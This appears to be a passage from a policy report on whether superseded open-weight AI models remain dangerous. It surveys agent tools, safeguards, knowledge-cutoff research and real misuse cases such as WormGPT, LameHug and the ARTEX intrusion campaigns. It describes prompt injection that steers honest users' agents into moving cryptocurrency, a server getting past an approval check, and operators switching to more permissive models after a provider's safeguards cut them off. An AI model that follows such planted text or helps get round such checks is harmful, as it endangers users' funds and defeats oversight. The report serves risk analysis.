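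**Payments.** The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* reports that the growth in payment servers includes a notable concentration in cryptocurrency, where a transfer may be impossible to reverse. Neither it nor Stein's paper shows how much money agents move. Criminals could always send money, so a payment tool mostly saves them labour. The newer danger is to honest users. Stein describes criminals who manipulated other people's agents into leaking secrets or transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Even a weak model can write such an attack, which can consist of a few misleading sentences on a web page, so an old model gains targets as more agents carry wallets.

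**Hiring people.** An agent with a browser and a means of payment could in principle post a job on a freelance website. Stein's classification has a category for tools that deal with humans, such as phone calls, but that shows only that such tools exist. A hired person could collect a parcel or visit a building, which no model can do from a server. But the attacker could hire the same person directly, so the agent again saves labour. It may also keep the attacker's name out of the arrangement.

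**Robots and laboratories.** Soria Parra and Delimarsky describe a server that lets a model direct anything from robot dogs to industrial machines in ordinary language, without changes to the robot's code. Stein's classification also lists laboratory tools, but he gives no figures for agents that order experiments. He finds that tools for risky occupations usually cover the safer subtasks, such as processing medical images rather than authorising prescriptions.

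Laboratory services are still the tools most likely to let an old model cause a new kind of harm. A browser or a payment tool does something the attacker could do anyway, whereas a laboratory could supply manual skill that the attacker lacks. If a service carried out written instructions from anyone, an old model's text might be enough to cause harm that it can't cause today. The risk would then depend largely on whether the laboratory checked its orders, since a customer with good instructions from any other source would be just as dangerous.

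### Identity checks, limits and blocks

The owner of an online service can close an account, refuse a payment or shut the service down. An old model's reach can therefore shrink after its training stops, because it can lose access to tools. How much it shrinks depends on where the check on access takes place.

MCP's best-known safeguard is human approval. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. This protects honest users from their own agents, but it doesn't stop an attacker, who controls the scaffold and can approve every call. It can also fail to protect honest users. Infosecurity Magazine reports a test in which a user gave a malicious server permanent permission to read one harmless file, and the server then obtained a sensitive file without another prompt.

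Server-side checks are harder to avoid. The specification requires servers to control access and limit how often a caller can use a tool, and the current draft lets them show different tools to callers with different permissions. But in Zuplo's survey, a quarter of servers had no authentication. A tool that runs on the attacker's own machine, such as a code interpreter, needs no outside permission.

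Payment limits work by making the attacker obtain something a model can't easily produce, such as verified identities. Suppose a service lets each account send $500 a day. Moving $100,000 in one day would then take 200 accounts. An agent could easily operate all 200, but if each must belong to a different verified person, the attacker has to steal or buy 200 identities. Cryptocurrency wallets that anyone can open without an identity check avoid this limit, at least until the attacker converts the money to cash.

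Blocks on automated traffic are probably the weakest of these defences. Stein says browser agents are hard to tell from human users, and the classification he uses includes tools that handle logins and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep programs out. Businesses also have a reason not to block agents altogether, because some agents act for customers. PayPal and Stripe, for example, publish official MCP servers for agents to use. Researchers have proposed giving agents IDs so that websites can admit known agents and block the rest, but an attacker with a stolen account might still get in as somebody else's agent.

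Stein suggests that regulators could require a human to authenticate large transfers and legal registrations. An attacker could do this by hand for one large theft. Authenticating thousands of small thefts would take back the labour that the agent had saved, but only if the rule also covered small transfers, where it would annoy honest customers most.

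## Does an old knowledge cutoff disarm a model?

A model's training data largely stop at a date called the knowledge cutoff, so a 2027 model used in 2032 starts with knowledge that is at least about five years old. Users can give it newer facts, like new tools, as text in its input. The old cutoff hardly matters for a job that needs no recent knowledge, or for one where the attacker can look up whatever is missing.

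### What goes stale

A model's knowledge of prices, software versions, who holds which job and security flaws goes out of date. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) counts 7,152 new entries in a public list of vulnerabilities in December 2025 alone. The ability to read code, write a program or follow an argument doesn't go out of date, and neither does most established science.

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's cutoff matters in programming by testing 13 models on functions from three popular Python libraries, using nine or ten versions of each library. Scores stayed flat for functions that had never changed, even in versions released after a model's cutoff. For functions that had changed, scores fell by 4.8 percentage points across versions from before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it.

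The scores of three open-weight Qwen3.5 models of different sizes fell at almost the same rate from older library versions to newer ones. The largest model averaged 80% on unchanged functions and 69% on changed ones, while the smallest averaged 63% and 55%. Letting closed models reason before answering raised their scores, but the gap between unchanged and changed functions still widened with newer versions.

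### The effective cutoff

Scores were already falling before the cutoff, probably because little code used the latest versions when developers collected the training data. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) define a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date that its knowledge of that source best matches. To find it, they measured how well each model predicted monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages. The RedPajama models had trained on a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, yet they best predicted versions from 2019.

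Cheng and colleagues found two causes. New web crawls contain many old pages, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies that differ slightly. The training data may therefore contain many old versions of a page for each current one.

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect with 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 and searched for dates when a model's scores suddenly dropped. Some models had two drops, perhaps because their developers added newer data in a later stage of training.

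| Open-weight model | Released | Stated cutoff | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | August 2024 | January 2023 and March 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | mid-2024 | September 2023 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | none | July 2024 |
| GLM-4.5 | August 2025 | none | March 2024 and January 2025 |

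Judging by the last measured drop, these models' knowledge was 7 to 23 months old on the day of release. That gap may be shrinking. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra was pre-trained on data up to September 2025 and later trained on data up to May 2026.

The same review found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot, which develop many of the strongest open models. Asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable. *Harness or Model?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's model, when asked repeatedly, gave answers ranging from July 2023 to July 2024. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may also know things from a few months after its stated cutoff. For open weights, only the release date gives a firm upper limit on how recent the model's knowledge can be.

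### Why scores fall on newer questions

Knowledge of the news drops steeply after a model's cutoff. The average score of gpt-oss-120b fell from 0.72 to 0.19 at its measured cutoff. It declined to answer only 32% of the later questions, so it mostly guessed. DeepSeek V3.1 declined 85%, which is more useful to an attacker because a scaffold can run a search when the model answers "I don't know". *TiEBe* (2025) also found that accuracy dropped markedly on events from 2023 to 2025 in a group of models that included Qwen 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 4 Maverick.

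In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), models' accuracy on medical guidelines fell roughly in a straight line as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the cutoff, probably because more text repeats the older guidelines. This suggests that models know long-established science best, so ending further training would do little to remove that knowledge.

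Tests on new programming problems can exaggerate how much ability a model loses after its knowledge cutoff. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) reports that on problems released after GPT-4o's cutoff, the model's success rate was 19 percentage points lower in Java, at 32.8%, and 14 points lower in Scala, at 21.6%. Its success rate stayed low but steady in OCaml and Haskell, which have much less published code. The drops probably occurred because GPT-4o had memorised some of the older Java and Scala solutions. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) gives similar evidence for Gemini 3 Pro, whose fixes for Linux kernel bugs matched the developers' own more often when the bugs predated its cutoff.

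If a model's scores drop on problems published after its cutoff because it had memorised the answers to earlier ones, the drop happens only once. The model can't recall the solution to a problem published one month after its cutoff any better than one published ten years after. Its scores on new problems would then settle at its real level of skill and fall further only if the kind of problem changed.

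### How retrieval supplies what is missing

Retrieval means fetching outside documents and placing them in the model's input while it works. In a typical system:

1. The model or the scaffold turns the task into a search query, such as the name and version of a program.
2. A search engine compares the query with a collection of documents and ranks the likely matches.
3. The scaffold selects a few passages that fit in the model's input.
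4. It adds them to the task, often with their dates and sources.
5. The model reads everything together and writes an answer or chooses an action. If something is still missing, the scaffold can search again.

The model starts its next task without the new information unless the scaffold saves it. But the collection's owner can keep it as current as they like, and searching for public documentation requires no special permission.

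Cipollone and colleagues provide a rough measure of the benefit. When they added a description of the right function, with its name removed, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points, more than the 8.3 points lost after the cutoff. The gain doesn't only reflect recovery of that loss, because the description also makes unchanged functions easier to identify. They also supplied the correct text themselves, whereas a real search may miss it. An earlier study cited in *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) retrieved documentation for particular library versions and found that this could improve code completion.

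Retrieval helps less when no document contains the answer. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) tested models on forecasting questions generated from daily news. Retrieving recent articles improved the forecasts, but accuracy still declined as the questions moved further from the models' training data.

#### Where it fails

A model with a search tool may not use it. Cipollone and colleagues gave Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool for 16,444 coding tasks, each of which stated the required library version. The model never searched, presumably because it didn't recognise that its knowledge was out of date. An attacker who controls the scaffold can avoid this by running a search before every task, though a bad query will still return the wrong documents.

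New text can also conflict with what the model learned. Even a model that has learned both an older fact and a newer one may answer with the older one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open-weight models on changes of office holder, such as a company's new chief executive. When a model could produce the newer name, it still preferred the older one 4% to 10% of the time. Adding a date to the question corrected 61% to 81% of those errors. A scaffold can easily add today's date to every prompt, but this can't supply a fact the model never learned. Cipollone and colleagues found that naming the library version hardly helped, probably for that reason.

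Agents have similar trouble with outdated notes. *STALE* (2026) tested whether models notice that stored information is no longer valid. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2% and the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B scored 31.3%. Models could often identify an outdated fact when asked directly, but went along with a request that assumed it was still true. An old model might likewise read a current manual correctly and then plan an attack around the previous version of the program.

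Long inputs are a further limit, since open models in the *Staying on Task* tests lost accuracy as their inputs grew. The problem could get worse as a model ages, because people write documentation for readers who know current technology. A note published a year after the cutoff may contain one unfamiliar idea, whereas one published ten years after may depend on a dozen, each needing an explanation that makes the input longer.

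Some ideas may therefore be too new for a model to learn from a short text. Llama-3.3-70B managed simple MCP tool calls without having seen the protocol in training, but MCP resembles older ways of calling software. Learning a new kind of processor or operating system from retrieved pages would be much harder. The studies here cover only the first year or two after a cutoff, so they provide little evidence about how models handle such large changes.

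### Newly disclosed vulnerabilities

A newly disclosed vulnerability is a good test of retrieval, because the missing fact is specific and often public. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 15 "one-day" flaws, which are public but not yet fixed on some systems. A GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of them with the public description and 7% without it. The description multiplied the odds of success by about 90, far more than any scaffold change in the earlier comparison. However, it also identified which flaw to look for, so the figure reflects more than the effect of supplying missing knowledge. The open models of the time exploited none of the 15, even with the description.

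A year later, the difference a description made was smaller. The best agents in *CVE-Bench* (2025) exploited up to 25% of flaws in web applications when given a description and 13% when not. Agents without a description could sometimes find an easier flaw than the one the testers intended.

*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tests the effect of the cutoff most directly. Its agents had to reproduce 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, given the developers' patches but no internet access. One configuration succeeded on 48.3% of flaws patched before the cutoff and 45.2% of those patched after it. A stronger configuration succeeded on 58.6% and 52.4%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only 58 older flaws and 42 newer ones, the study could have missed a real drop of 20 percentage points. The newest flaws also came at most about 17 months after the cutoff. The results are therefore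 evidence against a sudden collapse in performance after the cutoff, but they don't rule out a slow decline.

Open models have improved greatly since 2024. *CyberGym* (2025) tests whether an agent can reproduce a real flaw when given its description and the unpatched code. It covers 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects. In *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a model developer reports scores of 70.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 80.6% for GLM-5.3 and 82.9% for Kimi K3. Those models may have seen some of the flaws in training, since the benchmark dates from June 2025 and their developers state no cutoffs. The scores show that open models can now make good use of a description, but they don't measure how well the models would do on a flaw disclosed next year.

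*ReproBench* (2026) set agents the harder task of reproducing a known flaw from scratch. The open-weight GLM-5.2 had the highest average score, 64.6 out of 100, ahead of Sonnet 4.6 at 50.0. But only 11 of the 150 combinations of model and flaw came close to full success on the real target, so most of the points came from partial progress.

A description of a flaw is of little use to a model that lacks the skill to exploit it. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could turn known flaws in Linux and Windows into specific kinds of control over the system. Every agent received a description of the flaw and the patch. Adding a working example that triggered the flaw raised the overall success rate from 7.5% to 22.8%. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 15 of 45 tasks to 31, while the open-weight Kimi K2.5 went from none to two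 and Gemma 4 from none to one. Only four of the 40 flaws have identifiers from 2025, so the poor results probably reflect limited skill more than outdated knowledge.

An agent doesn't need to know about recent disclosures to find flaws that nobody has disclosed. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) had seven models search the Windows kernel on machines without network access. The three open-weight models each found 13 to 19 distinct, previously unknown bugs, compared with 25 to 116 for the leading closed models. Finding a bug is not the same as having a working attack, as the results from Jang and colleagues show. But these open models can probably keep finding such bugs for as long as Windows code stays similar enough for them to understand.

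### Does the decay grow with time?

A simple model shows how much depends on retrieval. Suppose that a fraction *r* of targets changes each year so much that the model's old knowledge no longer suffices. After *y* years, the share of unfamiliar targets is *u* = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*y*. If the model succeeds at rate *a* on familiar targets and *b* on unfamiliar ones, its overall success rate is

(1 − *u*) × *a* + *u* × *b*

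The stronger configuration in *Patch-to-PoC* suggests that *a* is 58.6% and that *b* is 52.4% when the patch is supplied. Assume that *r* is 20% and that *b* would be 10% without any documents.

| Years after the cutoff | Success with documents | Success without documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 59% |
| 5 | 54% | 26% |
| 10 | 53% | 15% |

With documents, the loss levels off because overall success can't fall below *b*. In practice, success would probably keep falling, since *b* itself should decline as the documents assume more knowledge that the model lacks. For widely documented software, a model with good retrieval would plausibly keep 80% to 95% of its original success rate after five years, not counting the effect of defenders' patches. The estimate for ten years is much less certain. For private systems without public documentation, the loss would be closer to the right-hand column,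 though small-scale fine-tuning might recover part of it.

Some targets are old, too. Cipollone and colleagues found that public code projects often specify library versions several years old, although some of those projects may be abandoned. Language models can add to the number of old targets. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) found that models chose library versions with known flaws in 37% to 56% of programming tasks. About 82% of those flaws were public before the model's cutoff, so stale training data were not the main cause.

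An old cutoff matters least where the harmful knowledge is old. Most of the biology and chemistry that a model could misuse will still be correct in 2037, though the model would miss newly published methods unless someone supplied them. Making abusive imagery requires no current facts. A fraudster needs current names, prices and bank procedures, but these fit into a short prompt, and what makes writing persuasive changes slowly. The cutoff limits a model more in attacks on new or privately documented systems, where the attacker has to find the missing information before the model can use it.

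## Do attackers and abusers use superseded open models?

An old model that can still do harmful work is dangerous only if someone uses it. In the cases that companies, police and researchers documented between 2023 and November 2026, attackers rarely used a language model more than a year old, but they regularly used one when a stronger model was free to download.

### WormGPT and the services that took its name

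In July 2023 SlashNext, an email-security company, found a chatbot called WormGPT for sale on a criminal forum. The seller said that it ran on GPT-J, which the nonprofit group EleutherAI had released in June 2021, and that he had trained it further on material about malware. Several stronger open models had appeared since GPT-J's release. SlashNext asked WormGPT for an email pressing an employee to pay a fake invoice, and found the result persuasive.

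The only evidence that WormGPT used GPT-J is the seller's claim in advertising it. The claim is still plausible, since writing a short email doesn't require a very capable model. SlashNext's test also doesn't show that anyone lost money to such an email. The seller closed the service in August 2023.

In 2025, Cato Networks, another security company, examined two later services with the WormGPT name. One sent its customers' requests to xAI's Grok model through the company's online service. The other used Mixtral, a Mistral open-weight model that was about ten months old when the service went on sale in October 2024. Neither seller had gone back to GPT-J, although anyone could still download it.

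### Stable Diffusion 1.5

The longest record of abuse of a released model concerns an image generator, not an agent: Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Runway published in October 2022. A month later Stability AI released version 2.0, after filtering explicit images out of its training data, but many users disliked it and stayed with 1.5. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1.5 was still the most popular model for generating explicit images. He had also found more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse in the public dataset that supplied its training images. He recommended that websites stop distributing versions of the model that lacked safeguards.

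People use open image models to make child sexual abuse material, though it's often hard to tell which version made a given image. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks this material, reported in October 2023 that users of one dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 generated images in a month. Its analysts judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal. The users favoured openly released Stable Diffusion models, which run on a home computer. In May 2024 American prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man over thousands of generated images, and Stability AI said he had used an earlier version of Stable Diffusion released by Runway.

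Runway removed its official copy from Hugging Face in August 2024, nearly two years after release, but other copies were already widespread. The old model appealed to abusers because it had fewer restrictions than its successor and many free add-ons written by volunteers.

Abusers have also taken up newer models. The Internet Watch Foundation confirmed 1,286 AI-generated abuse videos in the first half of 2025, compared with two in the first half of 2024, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates still images. Newer models made video possible, but the older model can still do as much harm as before.

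### LameHug and PromptLock

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described malware called LameHug that had been emailed to government offices. The team linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group that Western governments tie to Russian military intelligence. LameHug sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the same model that Wei and colleagues used in their hacking experiments. It then ran the commands the model returned, which collected information about the computer and copied documents. Alibaba had released the model eight months earlier, and both Alibaba and DeepSeek had released stronger ones since.

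Google's threat researchers later reported the same malware in live operations, so the case is well established. But the model contributed little. A programmer could have written such commands into the malware beforehand, and CERT-UA did not say whether the generated commands worked. The model also ran on Hugging Face's online service, which could have blocked the accounts that LameHug used.

PromptLock was a prototype that researchers at New York University had uploaded to a public malware-scanning site during testing. ESET, a Slovak security company, found it in August 2025 and called it the first known AI-powered ransomware, meaning software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. The researchers then recognised it as theirs. The program used gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released three weeks before ESET found it, to write its scripts while it ran.

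So PromptLock is a laboratory result and doesn't belong on a list of real AI attacks. It's still useful because it showed that a small open model on a private server could carry out the main stages of such an attack on test machines, using only about 23,000 tokens per run.

### Public scaffolds for attack

Starting in 2025, developers published general scaffolds for breaking into networks, usually as tools for authorised security testing. Villager, from a Chinese project called Cyberspike, used DeepSeek V3, which was about seven months old when Villager appeared in July 2025. According to ITPro's *This DeepSeek-powered pen testing tool could be a Cobalt Strike successor*, Villager had more than 10,000 downloads, and Straiker, the security company that studied it, says attackers already use it. The download count doesn't show how many of the people who downloaded it were criminals rather than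 security testers or curious people.

HexStrike AI connects a model to more than 150 security tools. In 2025, users of criminal forums claimed they had used it against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix equipment within hours. Such claims are weak evidence, but iTnews reports that Google's researchers have since seen attackers abuse HexStrike AI in break-ins they investigated.

Kaspersky, a Russian security company, has described the use of a third scaffold, CyberStrikeAI, against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The intruders broke in by hand and installed the agent about two weeks later. The agent then took three to four days to gain control of the administrators' accounts. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* doesn't name the model used. It describes the model as running on the attackers' own control server, which would make this one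 of the few known cases of private use. However, that description may apply only to the program that calls the model.

### The ARTEX attacks

ARTEX is the best-documented of these scaffolds. A developer who goes by Autumn-27 published it for free in July 2026, also for security testing. The user supplies the model, and ARTEX gives the agents a command line and a shared record of their findings. A planner divides the intrusion into tasks.

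On 7 October CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported that an attacker had used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions. It thought the attacker was an individual in China who wanted money. The FBI later said these attacks exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026).

Microsoft then linked ARTEX to a break-in at ConnectWise, a cloud backup company. It attributed the break-in to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. The FBI says the intruders gained access to the systems of more than 2,250 organisations further down the supply chain. In several cases, Storm-0940 went from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours.

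The largest known campaign came next. CrowdStrike found that Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group it has followed since 2021, had used ARTEX to target more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies, and American defence and semiconductor firms. ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek but also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. In one intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens, which would cost $17 to $644 with the open models priced earlier.

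A person chose the targets and stepped in at decision points with instructions in Chinese. In an attack on a Greek government body, that operator also supplied data leaked in 2022 and 2024. The agent got in because the victim had apparently never replaced the keys in that data. The agents mostly added speed and breadth. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a human intruder typed up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could issue more than 1,500, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). When one route failed, the agents tried another.

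Google's researchers agree on the main points. They have seen ARTEX in incidents since late August, some carried out by extortion gangs, and found the underlying techniques unchanged. One researcher, Rohit Nambiar, described the attackers as unskilled and said there was no evidence yet of attacks without a human in the loop. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), Microsoft also found no new techniques and noted that ARTEX does not try to hide its activity by default.

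#### Withdrawing the code

Autumn-27 took the code down on 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike's first report. Vapor Panda started using ARTEX on 17 October. By late November the security company Infrawatch had found more than 130 variants, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026). By then Microsoft had seen six groups use it, two of them North Korean. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, claimed ownership of the tool and began selling a commercial edition, though Microsoft doesn't connect ThreatBook with the attacks.

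It's harder to say how many people use ARTEX for crime. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 1,465 machines with an ARTEX control panel open to the public. About 650 looked like copies of one set-up, leaving roughly 815 that seem distinct, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026). Some of those probably belong to legitimate testers, as Silas Cutler of Censys acknowledges in UA.News' *Over 800 exposed Artex systems found online*. The count excludes panels behind a firewall.

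#### How many organisations did Vapor Panda break into?

CrowdStrike confirmed in its report that the group had installed a hidden means of access or begun to explore the network at nine organisations. But it told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets had been compromised.

The figures of nine and 140 rest on different standards of proof. Nine is a minimum. The figure of 140 is an estimate based on about 70% of the roughly 200 targets, which either had a confirmed compromise or showed signs of a successful intrusion that CrowdStrike accepted with moderate confidence. The Vanguard USA first reported the difference, but two weeks later it wrote only that the group had breached about 140 targets. Even nine break-ins at ministries and large companies in 11 days would be a serious result for one controller.

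### Which DeepSeek model, and who ran it?

News reports of CrowdStrike's findings on Vapor Panda mention DeepSeek but don't give the version. According to the FBI, DeepSeek's cheaper Flash models dominate on the ARTEX systems that attackers control. In the South Korean case, files the attacker left open to the public showed that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the main model, used alongside Claude Code and Grok, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026). DeepSeek had released V4-Pro in April 2026, so V4.1 Flash was at most about five months old. Vapor Panda probably used a model of similar age, since its campaign began only weeks later, but nobody has shown this publicly.

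For models already released, where the model ran matters more. Someone who runs the weights on private machines doesn't need anyone's permission. A hosting company can refuse a customer, replace the model or stop offering it, so an attack through a host only shows what the model can do while the host cooperates.

Most of the evidence points to attackers using hosted services. CrowdStrike expects Chinese groups to keep pairing ARTEX with "commercially available LLMs" (quoted in National Law Review, 2026). Amazon recorded ARTEX agents attacking its decoy machines in October and early November. In the most prominent campaign, the attackers stole access keys for AI services and used them to pay for the search for more keys. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, followed a lone Chinese-speaking hacker who ran DeepSeek in a different open agent framework. Forkast reports that he accessed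 the model through DeepSeek's own service. Unit 42 found that the damage it could confirm came from his manual work, while the agent mainly searched for targets.

The main suggestion to the contrary is in Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*, which says only that Vapor Panda may have saved money by running models in its own computing environment. So ARTEX is good evidence that recent open-weight models are capable enough for real intrusions, but weak evidence that attackers could carry out such intrusions without a host.

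They could probably make the change if they had to. ARTEX accepts any service that uses OpenAI's programming interface, which common free programs for private hosting also use. The main obstacle would be the cost of private machines.

There are a few other traces of private use. The South Korean company Genians found several indications that Kimsuky, a North Korean group, had used and experimented with local language models, but did not find what the group gained from them. Attackers can also use models on other people's servers. IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (January 2026) described strangers who asked many models how many states the US has, apparently to find company servers that lacked a password. Such a server could keep running an old model long after its owner had forgotten about it.

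### What the agents managed alone

Check Point, an Israeli security company, found ten ARTEX installations whose owners had left the full databases open. It could read the operators' instructions, which mostly set a goal and then asked about progress. Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026) and IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) describe three of the campaigns:

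| What the operator wanted | Duration | What the agents found | What was usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates for signing iPhone apps | about 2 weeks | more than 300 | 3 |
| Logins for a mobile game | about 5 days | more than 190,000 | about 6,000, estimated from a sample |
| Cryptocurrency | 4 days | 230 security findings | no money |

The hunt for certificates used DeepSeek and Kimi models and processed about 36 billion tokens. Check Point estimates that the models cost $700 to $1,500, or $230 to $500 per usable certificate.

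In the cryptocurrency campaign, the agents produced 400,791 messages. They sometimes mistook a normal reply from a payment service for proof that they had stolen something, which is an example of the verifier problem. IT-Online reports that the operator gave no further prompts after setting the goals, while Spider's Web reports that he let the agents look for new victims when the first attempts brought nothing. Both accounts show that current models can work unsupervised for days without earning the attacker anything, although the stolen game logins show that such work sometimes does earn something.

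### Why attackers chose DeepSeek over stronger models

TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, said in August 2026 that several hacking groups tied to the Chinese government liked DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful, is cheap to run and does not readily refuse hacking requests, NDTV reports. The firm based this conclusion on scripts and logs it had obtained from the groups. Its researchers had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, a stronger open-weight model, and believed that hackers found it too expensive. They added that they can't always identify the model used in an attack.

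Kimi K3 was only a month or two old at the time, so its absence is weak evidence of what attackers would do once they had more time with it. The Kimi models in October's certificate campaign may have included K3, but Spider's Web doesn't give a version. But the FBI agrees with TeamT5 that DeepSeek's Flash models are popular because of their low cost and lack of refusals.

Of these two reasons, only the high cost would fade if no new models were released. The copies already in circulation will always lack refusals, but K3's running cost would halve in about two years at the best-guess rate given earlier, and groups that can't afford it now could then switch to it.

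TeamT5 also says that state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they started delegating work to AI. The firm can count only the attacks it detects, and the groups may have had other reasons to become more active, so the increase doesn't show how much DeepSeek contributed.

### Attackers who prefer closed models

Many attackers want the best closed models and work to get them. Two reported attacks did not need open weights. Anthropic said that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against 30 organisations in September 2025. Between December 2025 and February 2026, one person used two commercial AI systems to break into nine Mexican government agencies, according to Express Computer's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* (2026). The systems carried out more than 5,000 commands.

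Criminal middlemen resell this access to commercial models, along with ways around the safeguards. ETN's *Rikolliset myyvät pääsyä kaupallisiin kielimalleihin* describes an operation that collected almost 3,000 working keys and logins from more than 1,700 machines in about seven weeks. EvilTokens, a fraud service, hides the choice of model from its customers. A product advertised as an unrestricted criminal AI may therefore be an ordinary hosted model under a different name, like the WormGPT that ran on Grok, and the model's provider can cut off access. Such products should not count as evidence about released weights unless somebody has identified the model.

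Others combine open and closed tools. Deepwatch, a security company, reports that suspected Chinese state operators used DeepSeek V4-Pro for reasoning and Claude Code to carry out actions on the computer. Three of the ten ARTEX systems that Check Point examined also had American models configured. One ARTEX operator used Anthropic's Opus 5.5, then only weeks old, until its safeguards intervened, and then switched to more permissive Chinese models.

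All this supports the view that attackers move to newer and better models when they can. But the Opus 5.5 operator continued with open models after the provider cut off his access. If closed models became harder to abuse, or governments withdrew them, more people would probably switch to open ones too.

### How far to trust the record

Most of these accounts come from companies that sell security products. CrowdStrike, for example, reports that Vapor Panda's operator told the agents to look for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's own sensor, and it advises organisations to install such software everywhere. The report may well be true, but it also promotes CrowdStrike's product. The central facts about ARTEX don't depend on a single company, since Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the FBI have all described attacks that used it. These sources aren't fully independent, though, because the FBI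 took at least one of its figures from Censys.

Investigators also notice some kinds of use much more easily than others. Anthropic and OpenAI can search their own records for abuse, but nobody keeps such records for models run on private machines. Check Point could examine ARTEX only because ten operators had been careless. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says that such attack frameworks create heavy traffic, which makes them easier to detect. A careful scammer who writes emails at home with a three-year-old model would leave almost no trace. Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it's doing the break-in* (2026) reports that Check Point lists self-hosted open models as one of four sources of AI for attackers, along with abused commercial services, stolen accounts and tools built for crime. The public cases probably understate how much attackers use self-hosted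 models.

With those limits in mind, the ages of the open models in real or apparent misuse are:

| Case | Open model | Age when misused | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT, 2023 | GPT-J, by the seller's account | 2 years | the seller's service |
| Abuse imagery, 2023 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | about 1 year | mostly private computers |
| Later WormGPT, 2024 | Mixtral | 10 months | unclear |
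| Villager, 2025 | DeepSeek V3 | 7 months | unclear |
| LameHug, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 8 months | Hugging Face |
| South Korean banks, 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 months at most | probably hosted |

In each of the language-model cases, a stronger open model was available at the time. Attackers will evidently accept a weaker model in exchange for a lower price, fewer refusals or less trouble. This weakens the idea that an old model loses its users as soon as a better one appears.

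The open models attackers have used were recent because a newer one has come out every few months, free of charge. Nobody who attacks networks has had to use one from five years ago. Under a freeze on new releases they would have to, but this has not yet happened with language models. The closest case is the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its immediate successor was worse for abusers' purposes, so they stayed with the old model, and other people kept improving the tools around it.

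## Does progress elsewhere make an old model less dangerous?

Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed useful to abusers partly because no defence reaches a model on a private computer. A bank's network is different, since the bank can fix it. The argument that old models become obsolete is about targets like the bank, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Closed models reach each new level of ability before open-weight models do.
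2. Defenders get to use those closed models before attackers have anything as good.
3. Defenders then find and fix most of the weaknesses that a weaker model could exploit.
4. The fixes reach the systems that attackers would target.
5. Closed models keep improving, so defenders stay ahead.

If all five hold, an old open model can do less harm each year, even though nobody can recall it. In eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Signals Potential AI-Driven Shift in Cybersecurity*, Rob Babb of the security company Seemplicity hoped for a modest version of this, in which large organisations would have fixed most of their easy flaws by the time attackers had comparable models.

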